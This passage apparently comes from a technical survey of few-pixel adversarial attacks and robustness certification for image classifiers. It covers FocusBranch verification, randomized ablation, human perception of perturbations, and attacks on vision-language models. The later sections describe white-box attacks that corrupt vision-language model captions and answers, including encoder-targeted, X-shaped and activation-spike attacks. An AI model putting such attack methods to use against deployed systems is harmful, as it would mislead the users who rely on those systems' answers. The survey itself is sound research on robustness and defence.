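*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) allows subproblems in which only some of the altered pixels have to lie in a given set, called the focus set. Each subproblem also has a level, which is the number of altered pixels that must come from the focus set when the attacker uses the whole budget.

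In this made-up example, the attacker may change four of eight pixels. The focus set is 1, 3, 7 and 8, and the level is 2.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the focus set | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Contribution | 4 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

With no focus set, the four largest contributions are 9, 8, 7 and 6, totaling 30. At level 2, two altered pixels must come from the focus set, where the largest contributions are 4 and 3. The two largest contributions from the remaining pixels are 9 and 8, so the total is 24. If the weighted sum for the original image is 27, subtracting these totals gives bounds of −3 and +3. Only the second bound proves this subproblem safe.

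FocusBranch splits any subproblem it can't prove. If the focus set has more pixels than the level requires, FocusBranch uses a covering design to divide the set into smaller ones. If the set has exactly as many pixels as the level requires, it creates a separate subproblem for each pixel it could add, with that pixel added to the set and the level raised by one.

For a five-pixel attack on an MNIST digit, the search might start with no focus set and then split into 784 subproblems, each with one pixel in its focus set. If FocusBranch proves that no change to pixel 300 and any four others alters the classifier's decision, it can drop every later subproblem that includes pixel 300. That proof covers about 15.5 billion sets of five pixels.

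FocusBranch first samples some subproblems to estimate which level would be fastest to start from. Starting at the highest level means keeping all altered pixels inside one block, as CoVerD does. FocusBranch often starts lower for fully connected networks, but for convolutional networks most of the speedup comes from checking many subproblems at the same time.

### How much FocusBranch can prove

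Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks: ten for MNIST, two for Fashion-MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They used 100 pictures for most networks, but ten for the CIFAR-10 network and the largest MNIST network. They limited FocusBranch to 30 minutes per picture, or an hour for the largest MNIST network.

The success rates cover only "candidate" cases, in which the network classifies the picture correctly and no change within the pixel budget is already known to alter its decision. Deng and colleagues first ran σ-zero to find such changes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they used known attacks from earlier work.

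| Pixels changed | Candidate cases | Proven by FocusBranch | Proven by CoVerD with the hull bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 849 | 98.8% | 92.1% |
| 5 | 740 | 86.6% | 50.7% |
| 6 | 646 | 56.8% | 20.3% |

At five pixels, FocusBranch proved 87.2% of candidates on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones. The best earlier tool, CoVerD with the hull bound, proved 42.5% and 61.4%. These figures exclude the CIFAR-10 network and the largest MNIST network, which Deng and colleagues tested only at three pixels.

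Counting every picture gives a lower but more useful figure. The five-pixel tests covered 1,100 combinations of network and picture. In 42 of these, the network misclassified the original picture, and attacks had already succeeded on another 318. FocusBranch proved 641 safe and left 99 unproven. Robust accuracy therefore lies between 58.3% and 67.3%, a much narrower range than attacks or proofs alone could give.

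The networks are very small. Twelve have between 384 and 4,852 units, and the largest has 34,688. The first layer alone of the all-convolutional network in the one-pixel experiments computes about 98,000 values. On the CIFAR-10 network, FocusBranch proved four of five candidates robust to three-pixel changes. Five cases are too few to say much about colour photographs.

Five of the six fully connected networks had also been trained against few-pixel changes with a method meant to make proofs easier. On the sixth, FocusBranch proved 69.1% of candidates at five pixels, well below the group's average.

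On one fully connected network, much of FocusBranch's gain over the earlier tool seems to come from a faster program, including its ability to check subproblems in batches, rather than from the new way of splitting problems. The earlier tool proved 31 of 70 five-pixel cases and FocusBranch proved 61. When Deng and colleagues made FocusBranch always start at the highest level, as the earlier tool does, it still proved 56.

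### Randomized ablation

Exact verification of a large photograph classifier is not yet feasible. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, get guarantees for larger images by changing how the classifier reaches its decision. Their program makes many copies of an image, keeps a few random pixels in each and marks the rest as missing. A network trained on such copies classifies each one, and the program chooses the class with the most votes.

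An attacker who changes a few pixels can affect only the copies that happen to keep at least one of them. For an image of *d* pixels, with *r* kept in each copy and *k* altered, the share of affected copies is:

Δ = 1 − (ways to choose *r* of the *d* − *k* unaltered pixels) / (ways to choose *r* of all *d* pixels)

For a CIFAR-10 picture with 75 of its 1,024 pixels kept and five altered, we can calculate this one altered pixel at a time. The first is missing from a copy with probability 949/1,024. If it is missing, the second is missing with probability 948/1,023, and so on:

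Δ = 1 − (949/1,024 × 948/1,023 × 947/1,022 × 946/1,021 × 945/1,020) ≈ 31.7%

The other 68.3% of copies are unchanged, so the network gives them the same labels. In the worst case, every affected copy switches its vote from the winning class to the same rival. The winner then loses 31.7 percentage points, so it is sure to keep a majority if it started with more than 81.7% of the votes. This holds for any network and any choice of colours.

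A winning class with slightly fewer votes than the majority rule requires may still be safe. If the winner has 80% and the runner-up 10%, the worst five-pixel change leaves them with 48.3% and 41.7%, so the winner still leads. Levine and Feizi give a second rule for such cases, but it requires reliable estimates for every class, so their experiments use the majority rule.

There are far too many possible copies to classify them all, so Levine and Feizi use 1,000 random copies to pick the likely winner and another 10,000 to estimate a lower limit on its share of the votes, with 95% confidence. The certificate is therefore statistical, with up to a 5% chance that the estimated limit for a given image is too high. Using more copies can reduce that chance.

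### Certified sizes and lost accuracy

A network that is given only a few pixels makes more mistakes on ordinary images. The table compares the voting classifier with ordinary networks. The median certified size is the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half of the test images have a certificate for the correct label.

| Images | Pixels kept | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with voting | Median certified size |
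|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 85.2% | 4 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

On CIFAR-10, the voting classifier with 75 pixels loses about 15 points of accuracy, but at least half of its test pictures are certified against any seven-pixel change. An ordinary ResNet-18 failed on most pictures after five pixels changed. The ImageNet result comes from 400 photographs, and 16 pixels are about 0.03% of each one.

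Keeping more pixels makes the network more accurate, but it also lets the attacker affect more copies. On MNIST, the median certified size was zero with 10 pixels kept, rose to eight with 40 or 45, and fell to four with 100.

Even a unanimous vote can't certify a CIFAR-10 decision against more than nine changed pixels when each copy keeps 75 pixels, because changing ten can affect more than half of the copies.

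The certificates probably understate how robust the voting classifier is, because they assume that every affected copy switches to the same rival class. On 275 MNIST digits, a black-box attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to make the classifier err or decline to answer, compared with the certified median of eight. The true median could be anywhere between the two, because a better attack might need fewer pixels.

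The voting classifier is also slow because each decision takes thousands of runs of the network, even when the image is unaltered.

### Improvements to ablation

Marking pixels as missing works much better than replacing them with random colours. Lee and colleagues used random colours in work published the same year, and Levine and Feizi compared the results. The median certified size on MNIST was four pixels with random colours and eight with missing pixels. On ImageNet, it was one channel value of a single pixel with random colours and 16 whole pixels with missing pixels. The network can't distinguish randomly coloured pixels from genuine ones, so each copy gives it less information.

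*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) extends randomized ablation to systems that return several likely labels. The extended method certifies that the correct label stays among the top few, which is useful when an image could reasonably have more than one label. The paper proves that its bound is almost the best possible for this method, and suggests that using information about the underlying network as well as its votes could increase the certified sizes.

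## What people see and what models respond to

A certificate is useful only if the classifier's original answer is still right for the altered image, which depends on what people see in it.

Saying that people are "unaffected" by these changes can mean that they don't detect the change, that they give the image the same label, or that their choice isn't biased when an experimenter allows only two answers. A white dot on a photograph of a cat is easy to detect but doesn't make anyone call the cat a dog. A change that nobody notices could still bias a viewer's choice between two answers.

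### Why a dot is visible and a one-level change usually isn't

A detection threshold is the smallest difference from the background that viewers can reliably see, and it depends on how bright the background is. *Human visual perception‐based grayscale contrast enhancement with adaptive window settings* gives a formula, based on viewing experiments, that puts the threshold at 20 levels on black, 3 on mid-grey and 6 on white. A one-level change is below all of these. The one-pixel attacks by Su and colleagues moved each colour channel by 123 to 145 levels on average, at least six times the highest threshold.

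Whether people notice a change depends on colour as well as brightness. On CIEDE2000, a standard scale of colour difference designed to match human vision, black and white are 100 apart. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people generally can't see differences below 1, can see those between 1 and 2 on close examination, and notice those between 2 and 10 at a glance. Raising all three channels of a mid-grey by one level gives a difference of about 0.4. Raising red and blue by one level while lowering green by one gives about 1.8, because the grey becomes slightly purple.

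People can sometimes see a change of one level. *Perceived contrast on displays with different luminance ranges* describes a test pattern whose light and dark parts differed by one step in red and green, on a scale finer than 8 bits. Its contrast was 0.51 just-noticeable differences. If that scale had 1,024 steps, one level of an ordinary 8-bit image would be about four times as large, or roughly two just-noticeable differences. *Optimisation and Assessment of Three Modern Touch Screen Tablet Computers*, a paper on eyesight tests, calls the brightness steps of an 8-bit display "relatively coarse".

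A careful viewer with a good screen might see a one-level change across a broad, smooth area. Adversarial perturbations are harder to see, mainly because they tend to vary from pixel to pixel and the eye is worse at picking out fine detail. This also helps hide a single altered pixel in a large photograph on a sharp screen, but when a CIFAR-10 image is enlarged to a comfortable size, each pixel becomes a visible square.

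The dot and the one-level change in the earlier example had similar Euclidean lengths, 1.73 and 1.52, so length is a poor guide to visibility.

### Hiding changes in texture

A busy background can make a mark harder to detect, an effect called masking. A grey speck shows up in a clear sky but can disappear in gravel.

How well a background masks a target depends on how their light and dark parts align, as well as on how much texture the background has. *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* tested whether a target is harder to find when its structure resembles the background's, and found that observers were most sensitive to the most similar targets. This was because a target increases the local contrast when its light parts fall on the background's light parts. Shifting the target relative to the background could make it easily visible or undetectable. *Phase-dependent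 asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* likewise found that both the kind of texture and its alignment with the target substantially affected detection.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, used texture to hide changes to a limited number of pixels. In their main example, an attack with no cap on how much each pixel could change altered only 0.04% of the pixels, but the changes were clearly visible. A second attack used the same cap for every pixel and altered 2.7% of them, and the changes were still visible. A third also altered 2.7%, but set each pixel's cap according to the pixels around it, and Croce and Hein describe the result as imperceivable.

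For each channel value, their program measures the spread (standard deviation) of the value and its two neighbours across, then does the same with the neighbours above and below:

largest change = κ × √(smaller of the two spreads) × current value

κ limits the strength of the attack. For example, a value of 0.50 might have neighbours of 0.40 and 0.60 to either side, and 0.45 and 0.55 above and below, giving spreads of about 0.082 horizontally and 0.041 vertically. With κ at 0.4, which Croce and Hein used for CIFAR-10, the value can change by 0.4 × √0.041 × 0.50, or about 10 levels. In a plain sky both spreads are zero, so nothing can change. Pixels along the edge of an upright pole can't change either, because they match the pixels above and below them. The rule also moves the three channels together, so it mostly alters a pixel's brightness and not its hue.

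Hiding the changes makes the attack much weaker. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, changing 10 pixels freely left 2.2% robust accuracy, while changing up to 100 pixels under the texture rule left 27.6%. Croce and Hein support their claim about visibility with example pictures, some of them enlarged. The examples are persuasive, but a count of how often viewers could pick out the altered picture would be stronger evidence.

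### Briefly shown pictures

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether changes designed to fool networks also affect people's answers. They showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of black-and-white static, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". People make mistakes after such a short exposure even on unaltered pictures, which makes small effects easier to measure.

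Elsayed and colleagues designed perturbations to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that blurs the outer parts of the picture roughly as the eye does. The perturbations changed channel values by up to 32 levels, enough for people to notice.

Any added noise might make people less accurate, so some pictures carried the same perturbation turned upside down. The flipped noise has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. On two networks that were not used to design the perturbations, the upside-down version changed fewer than 1.5% of answers, while the upright version succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

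People made more mistakes with the proper version than with the upside-down one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval). With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate on the proper version, and the other 13 were not.

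In another test, neither available answer was correct. A participant might see an aeroplane altered by up to 40 levels towards "dog" and have to choose "cat" or "dog". In all three groups of pictures, people chose the perturbation's target label more than half the time. General damage to the image can't easily explain that, because it wouldn't favour one wrong answer over the other.

With no time limit, people generally gave the altered pictures their original labels. But when Veerabadran and colleagues gave about 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the actual perturbation and 8.9% with the control. The perturbation may have covered up parts of some animals that help people identify them.

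### Forced choices with very small changes

Veerabadran and colleagues then used much smaller perturbations, of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, and let people look for as long as they liked. Each participant saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. Since both versions showed the same thing, the content of the original photograph gave participants no reason to choose one over the other.

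| Versions of the photograph | Example question | Participants | Bias above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat altered to seem more cat-like to networks, and the same cat altered to seem less so | Which is more cat-like? | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| An omelette altered towards "cat", and the same omelette with that perturbation mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| An omelette altered towards "cat", and the same omelette altered towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? (or truck-like) | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

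The biases are averages over the four perturbation sizes, and larger perturbations produced more bias. The experimenters also asked each participant some questions with obvious answers and discarded the data of those who failed these checks.

Each design addresses a weakness in another. In the cat experiment, people might simply have preferred the sharper picture. The mirrored perturbation controls for the strength of the noise, but it may be less noticeable than the original. In the last experiment, people saw the same pair of pictures under both questions, and their choices changed with the question. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture would not explain this change. But asking which omelette looks more like a cat is strange, and people may interpret the question in different ways.

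Even perturbations of two levels produced a reliable bias in all three experiments. In the last experiment, 52% of people's choices were for the version that the perturbation favoured, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to design the perturbations.

The effect on people is small. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were coin tosses, a rate of 52% would mean that it determined 4% of people's choices, compared with about 71% of the network's. The experiment was large enough to detect such a small bias. If the trials were split evenly among the four sizes, participants made about 9,300 choices at the two-level size. The standardised effect size, Cohen's *d*, was 0.18, so the average bias was less than a fifth of the typical variation between people.

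A small but reliable bias shows that the perturbation carries some information that human vision can pick up, and that it shifts the choices of people and networks in the same direction. This doesn't mean people would mislabel the picture, since participants in a separate task with single pictures made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. The biases of people and networks on individual pictures were also only weakly correlated (0.13 to 0.29), so a picture that strongly biases a network may not strongly bias people.

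The smallest perturbation was twice the size of a one-level change, and it could cover the whole picture. The bias shrank with the size of the perturbation, so a one-level change would presumably produce even less bias. The result is also weak evidence about isolated bright pixels, which people can see but in which they may see no hint of another class.

Other experiments suggest that agreement between people and networks depends heavily on the test. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the labels that machines gave to fooling images, including some that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak, varied widely between participants and images, and fell to near chance when they controlled for the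 choice of images and answer options. Some participants had apparently made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Most of these images were not lightly altered photographs, so the dispute bears only indirectly on the two-level result, but it shows why the choice of wrong answers matters in a forced-choice test.

### How well size matches what people see

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) checked whether images that are close by the usual measures also look alike. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small pictures. One group saw unaltered pictures. A second saw pictures altered to fool a network but not people, and a third saw pictures altered by a similar amount, but to fool both.

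A team member used a photo editor to move pen strokes in the third group's digit pictures. A program altered the colour pictures using SSIM, a score of how well the local structure of two images matches. It kept SSIM high for the second group and low for the third.

| Size of the change | People's accuracy, unaltered | Altered to fool the network only | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
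| ℓ0: about 35 to 38 pixels of an MNIST digit | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2: length 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞: about 25 levels, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The ℓ0 result is the clearest. Two changes each affected about 5% of the pixels, but people read the digits almost perfectly after one and almost always misread them after the other. The position of the changed pixels made the difference, because scattered specks leave a 7 recognizable, while a new stroke can turn it into a 9.

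These changes are much larger than the smallest ones that fool networks. Moving every channel value of a CIFAR-10 picture by one level produces a change of length 0.22, compared with 6 in this test. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits might make it impossible to mislead people. Their experiment therefore shows that the usual measures don't separate harmless changes from meaningful ones at the sizes tested, but not that one-level changes alter what people see.

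The measures also fail when a large numerical change is hard to see. Rotating or shifting a picture slightly leaves it looking the same but changes nearly every channel value. In two such examples, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differed.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a similar example with digits. Measured by ℓ0, ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and ℓ2, a digit can be closer to a digit of another class than to a noisy copy of itself. The nearest pair by ℓ0 was a 3 and a 7 that differed in 63 pixels.

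*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures of image change with people's judgements of when an image had just noticeably changed, and none matched well. The closest was the 3-norm, the cube root of the sum of the cubed changes, which gives large changes more weight than Euclidean length does. It is 1.44 for the black-to-white dot in a 224 by 224 photograph and 0.21 for a one-level change everywhere, so it at least ranks the visible change much higher.

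*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested LPIPS, a distance between the features that a neural network computes from two images. Across several kinds of attack, LPIPS distance correlated well with how easily people noticed the change. The earlier experiment had found that distances between network features did not match people's judgements, but it tested simpler distances and asked about changes at the edge of visibility. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) has people, rather than a formula, choose the most similar images during the attack. Different people made consistent choices, but these could differ from a ranking by ℓ1 size.

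### Changes that a model ought to notice

If a small change to an image turns a 3 into a 5, a classifier that still answers "3" is wrong, even though a standard robustness test would count that answer as correct. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example.

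They made these images without consulting any classifier:

1. The program takes a test digit and searches the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts.
2. It finds the pixels that differ between the two and sorts them into clusters.
3. It copies some of the clusters onto the original digit, looking for the fewest changes that complete the new digit.

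Tramèr and colleagues made 100 such images and showed them to 40 people, mixed with other altered and unaltered digits. At least 70% of viewers agreed on a new label for 55 of the 100. The successful changes involved a median of 25 pixels, and in one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

When a change to an image led people to label it differently, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 80% of the time. The three networks that best resisted pixel changes agreed only 27%, 38% and 47% of the time. Some of the images were changed more than those networks were designed to withstand, so these disagreements don't always mean the defence failed to do what it was designed to do. Training a network to ignore larger changes made it more likely to ignore meaningful ones.

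The same problem affected a certified network. Its designers had proved that at least 87% of its MNIST answers would match the original labels after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, or 102 levels. Tramèr and colleagues edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and viewers gave 88% of them a new label. The network agreed with the viewers on only 12%. The proof was correct, but the limit it used allowed changes that alter the right answer.

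Much smaller limits are probably safer. The exact proofs for MNIST digits covered at most six changed pixels, and randomized ablation certified a median of eight, well below the 20 to 25 that changed people's labels. Some digits, such as a 1 that already resembles a 7, may still change class with fewer pixels than this search could find. In photographs, the danger depends on what is in the picture, since a few dozen pixels can completely cover a small object.

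A better measure of distance won't easily solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a measure that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone with such a measure could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

A network can ignore meaningful changes and still score well on ordinary tests by relying on a clue that usually matches the right label. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, though it doesn't define one. Small changes barely affect that number. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, though those trained to resist large changes still agreed less often than an ordinary network did.

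### Real patterns or mistakes

There are two competing explanations for why networks respond to changes that people ignore. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the networks use brittle patterns that do predict the label. The other explanation is that the changes exploit faults in a particular network and have little to do with real cats or dogs.

The best evidence that the patterns are real comes from an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures that looked mislabelled. In one version, they chose each new label at random, so the visible animal gave no clue to the label and the network could learn only from the perturbations. They also built pictures that kept only the patterns a robust network used, and ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network.

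*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the brittle patterns are less useful in general than ordinary image features. If they were equally useful, a network should be able to learn good all-purpose descriptions of images from them alone. A pattern can help with one way of training a classifier but be a shortcut with little value elsewhere.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes a middle position, proposing that many brittle patterns are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If a network relies heavily on such a piece, an attacker can use it to change the network's decision without redrawing the whole animal. This would help explain why perturbations can slightly bias people, who also use noses and whiskers but use the rest of the animal too.

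The most recent of these studies, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), treats the two readings as descriptions of different images. It separates adversarial images that use brittle but predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights without adding or removing such patterns. Nakkiran had already constructed examples of the second kind. If both kinds are common, researchers still need to determine how many failures belong to each, and the proportions may differ between attacks.

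The design of the experiments with people probably favoured real patterns. Both teams built their perturbations to fool several networks at once, which tends to filter out the quirks of any single network. An attack on only one network, such as the one-level attack on Inception v3, isn't filtered this way. The human bias is therefore some evidence that people and networks respond to some of the same faint but real patterns, but it doesn't show what proportion of ordinary attacks use them.

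A perturbation spread over the whole picture can imitate a faint pattern in the training data, such as the JPEG grid that Carlini and Farid suspected their detector had learned. One bright green pixel seems less likely to be a natural sign of a dog, so failures caused by isolated pixels seem more likely to be mistakes. Changes found on one network sometimes fool another, as Zhong and Liu found with 20 pixels, but this doesn't prove that the networks learned a useful pattern, because networks of similar design can also share mistakes.

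## Vision-language models and images processed in real use

A vision-language model takes an image and text, such as a question, and answers in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Altering the image can therefore make a caption or an answer wrong, as well as a label. An attack's success is also harder to measure, because a caption can be worded differently and still be correct.

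In everyday use, images rarely reach a model exactly as they were made. Apps shrink them, websites compress them, and cameras record printed images only approximately. Each step can erase a small change, but some kinds of change survive much better than others.

### From pixels to tokens

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) describes how vision-language models work. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), a projector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them along with the question and generates the answer.

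Most encoders are vision transformers, which first cut the picture into square patches. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 channel values, and the encoder turns them into a vector whose entries are different weighted sums of those values. At this stage, changing one pixel affects only one patch's vector, though it can alter every entry in it. The next layers use attention, which lets each patch's vector take in information from all the others, so the effect can reach the whole picture in a single layer. In the convolutional networks used in the one-pixel experiments, the effect had to spread outwards layer by layer. Changing every channel value by one level alters every patch from the start.

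The language model receives the picture as tokens, the same kind of unit it uses for words, and each token may represent several patches. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) lists seven models that turned each picture into a 16-by-16 grid of tokens and one, Pixtral-12B, that used a 32-by-32 grid.

An attacker can save a lot of computation by targeting only the image encoder and ignoring the language model. In the four models that Zini and colleagues tested, the encoder held only 1.6% to 18% of the parameters. They used white-box access to the encoder to change each channel value by up to about 13 levels, pushing the encoder's output away from its output for the original image. A separate language model judged that at least 93% of the resulting descriptions no longer matched the originals. Making a model describe a specific different picture worked only 2% to 41% of the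 time.

Raising the limit from 13 to 51 levels barely improved the first result, so a limit below 13 might have worked too. But Zini and colleagues didn't report a smaller one, and 13 levels is much larger than a lowest-bit change, which is one level.

### Changes along two diagonal lines

Hu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *XSPA*, tested a sparser attack that can change only the pixels on two diagonal lines that form an X. In a 384 by 384 pixel image, the lines contain 1,532 pixels, or 1.04% of the total, enough for two full diagonals about two pixels wide. By default, the attack can change each channel value on the lines by up to 64 levels.

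The attack uses white-box access to a CLIP encoder. CLIP models turn pictures and written descriptions into vectors that can be compared, so they can classify a picture by choosing the label whose description has the closest vector. The attack changes the picture so that its vector moves away from descriptions of its real content and towards wrong ones. At each step it also resizes and pads the picture at random, so that the changes don't depend too closely on one encoder.

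Hu and colleagues altered 300 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Accuracy fell from 97% to 30% on OpenCLIP, from 93% to 41% on OpenAI's CLIP, and from 98% to 61–64% on two other models. They then gave altered pictures to six vision-language models without adapting the attack to them. GPT-4, a language model, scored the captions and answers out of 100.

| Model | Captions, original | Captions, altered | Answers, original | Answers, altered |
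|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 | 46.4 | 68.0 | 47.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 | 44.2 | 64.0 | 48.9 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 | 11.6 | 45.0 | 14.3 |
| BLIP-2, smaller encoder | 75.1 | 21.9 | 63.0 | 18.8 |
| BLIP-2, larger encoder | 75.0 | 59.0 | 54.0 | 19.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 40.9 | 68.0 | 44.7 |

These drops are large, but the attacker had access to a model related to part of each target, because all six models process images through a CLIP-type encoder. The six models are also fairly old.

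The scores are rough. When GPT-4 and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the same captions, their scores correlated at only 0.58, and Hu and colleagues treat the caption results as secondary evidence. The two models agreed on 93% of the question answers. However, the original and altered answer scores may not cover the same questions, because the original scores are all whole percentages, while 14.29% and 18.75% can't come from 100 questions.

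The attack was better at making answers wrong than at producing the answers the attacker wanted. In a stricter test on 214 pictures, it made the CLIP encoder assign the attacker's label 83% of the time. But the captions never mentioned the object that label named, and for only nine pictures did at least one question get the answer the attacker intended.

The X shape isn't especially powerful either. With the same number of pixels and the same limit on each, changing the pixels with the largest gradients produced the attacker's label 94% of the time on OpenCLIP, compared with 83% for the X. Still, the X worked notably well for a pattern with fixed positions, since finding harmful positions is the hard part of most few-pixel attacks. Its large pixel budget helps explain this. The X has 1,532 pixels, and an ordinary ResNet-50 failed on nearly every photograph after a search changed 100 well-chosen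 ones.

The paper's appendix doesn't support the word "imperceptible" in its title. Hu and colleagues had no ratings from people, and when they asked GPT-4o to rate how natural the pictures looked on a four-point scale, the average fell from 3.65 to between 2.71 and 2.89. A change of 64 levels is also well above the detection thresholds for a plain background, although texture could hide some of it.

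### One-level changes and massive activations

Ngnawé and colleagues studied how a one-level change can affect a model internally. Some language models produce massive activations, or spikes, in which a few of a token's internal numbers become thousands of times larger than usual. In most language models, a spike appears at the start of the text whatever the input. Ten of 25 vision-language models also produced spikes on picture tokens, and these spikes depended on the picture.

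A spike appears when a token's vector points far enough in a particular direction as it enters one block of the language model. The attack uses the gradient to find pixel changes that create a spike by turning a token's vector towards that direction, or remove one by turning the tokens' vectors away from it. This requires full white-box access.

The table shows the results for eight Qwen and InternVL models when each channel value could change by at most one level. The yes-or-no questions asked whether an object was in the picture. The last column comes from a separate test with open questions, such as what colour something is.

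| Model | Spike created | Spike removed | Yes-or-no answers unchanged | Accuracy on open questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 100% | 95% | 99% | 72.0%, 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95% | 100% | 93% | 73.9%, 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75.1%, 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 100% | 98% | 72.6%, 70.1% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 80% | 100% | 100% | 63.8%, 58.9% |
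| InternVL3.5-8B | 100% | 98% | 100% | 65.2%, 62.3% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 100% | 95% | 100% | 63.4%, 62.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75.0%, 76.3% |

(Each figure in the first two columns comes from at most 40 pictures, and the removal rate for InternVL3.5-38B from only seven.)

Ngnawé and colleagues checked these spikes on saved images, so rounding to whole numbers had not undone the changes. A limit of two levels raised the rate of created spikes only slightly, from 53% to 58% on InternVL3.5-38B and from 80% to 85% on InternVL3.5-4B.

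The attack affected answers much less than activations. In one example, it raised InternVL3.5-14B's largest activation from 204 to 19,628 times the typical size, but the model answered "cheese" both times. The probabilities behind the yes-or-no answers also hardly changed, with a median KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) between about a millionth and a hundredth. Ordinary JPEG compression changed 12% of InternVL3.5-8B's yes-or-no answers in a test with 200 questions, while the one-level attack changed none of 80.

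Accuracy on open questions fell by 1.2 to 4.9 points for six models and rose slightly for two. The largest fall, for InternVL3.5-4B, was about seven of 151 questions. Caption scores fell for seven of the eight models, mostly by small amounts.

The spikes may not have caused these drops. When Ngnawé and colleagues suppressed spikes by editing the models' internal values, without changing the images, 1,599 of 1,600 yes-or-no answers from these eight models stayed the same. Accuracy on open questions changed by at most 0.6 points. The larger drops after the attack may therefore come from other effects of the pixel changes, or partly from chance.

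These results don't show that the models' answers are robust to one-level changes, because the attack aimed only at the spike and stopped as soon as it succeeded. An attack aimed at the answers might be much more effective at changing them. The experiment is better evidence that a model can change greatly internally while its answer stays the same. That could matter for methods that use spikes to compress a model's memory or to watermark the model.

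### Shifting the whole picture

A vision-language model's answers can also change when nobody is trying to change them. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) made harmless edits to pictures and asked models the same questions again. In their opening example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "yes" when asked whether a picture shows two monarch butterflies, but "no" after the picture is shifted two pixels to the left.

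A shift alters nearly every channel value in a detailed photograph and can change many of them by far more than one level, especially along edges. The result therefore doesn't show how models respond to a few altered pixels or to lowest-bit flips. A shift also moves objects relative to the borders between patches, which may partly explain why answers change.

The main tests shifted pictures by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels in either direction, and pixels that moved off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. On NaturalBench, a set of questions about photographs, five open models changed 4% to 8% of their answers. Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested two commercial models, using only their outputs and the first 560 pictures. GPT-4o changed 8% of its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed 7%.

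The changes were concentrated in certain questions. GPT-4o's answers changed at least once on 19% of questions. If each of the eight shifts had an independent 8% chance of changing an answer, that share would have been about 49% (1 − 0.92⁸). Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the open models, was 88% accurate on questions whose answers stayed the same under all 27 visual edits, compared with 79% overall. Unstable answers may therefore often be low-confidence ones, although the probabilities in the butterfly example varied widely instead of staying near 50%.

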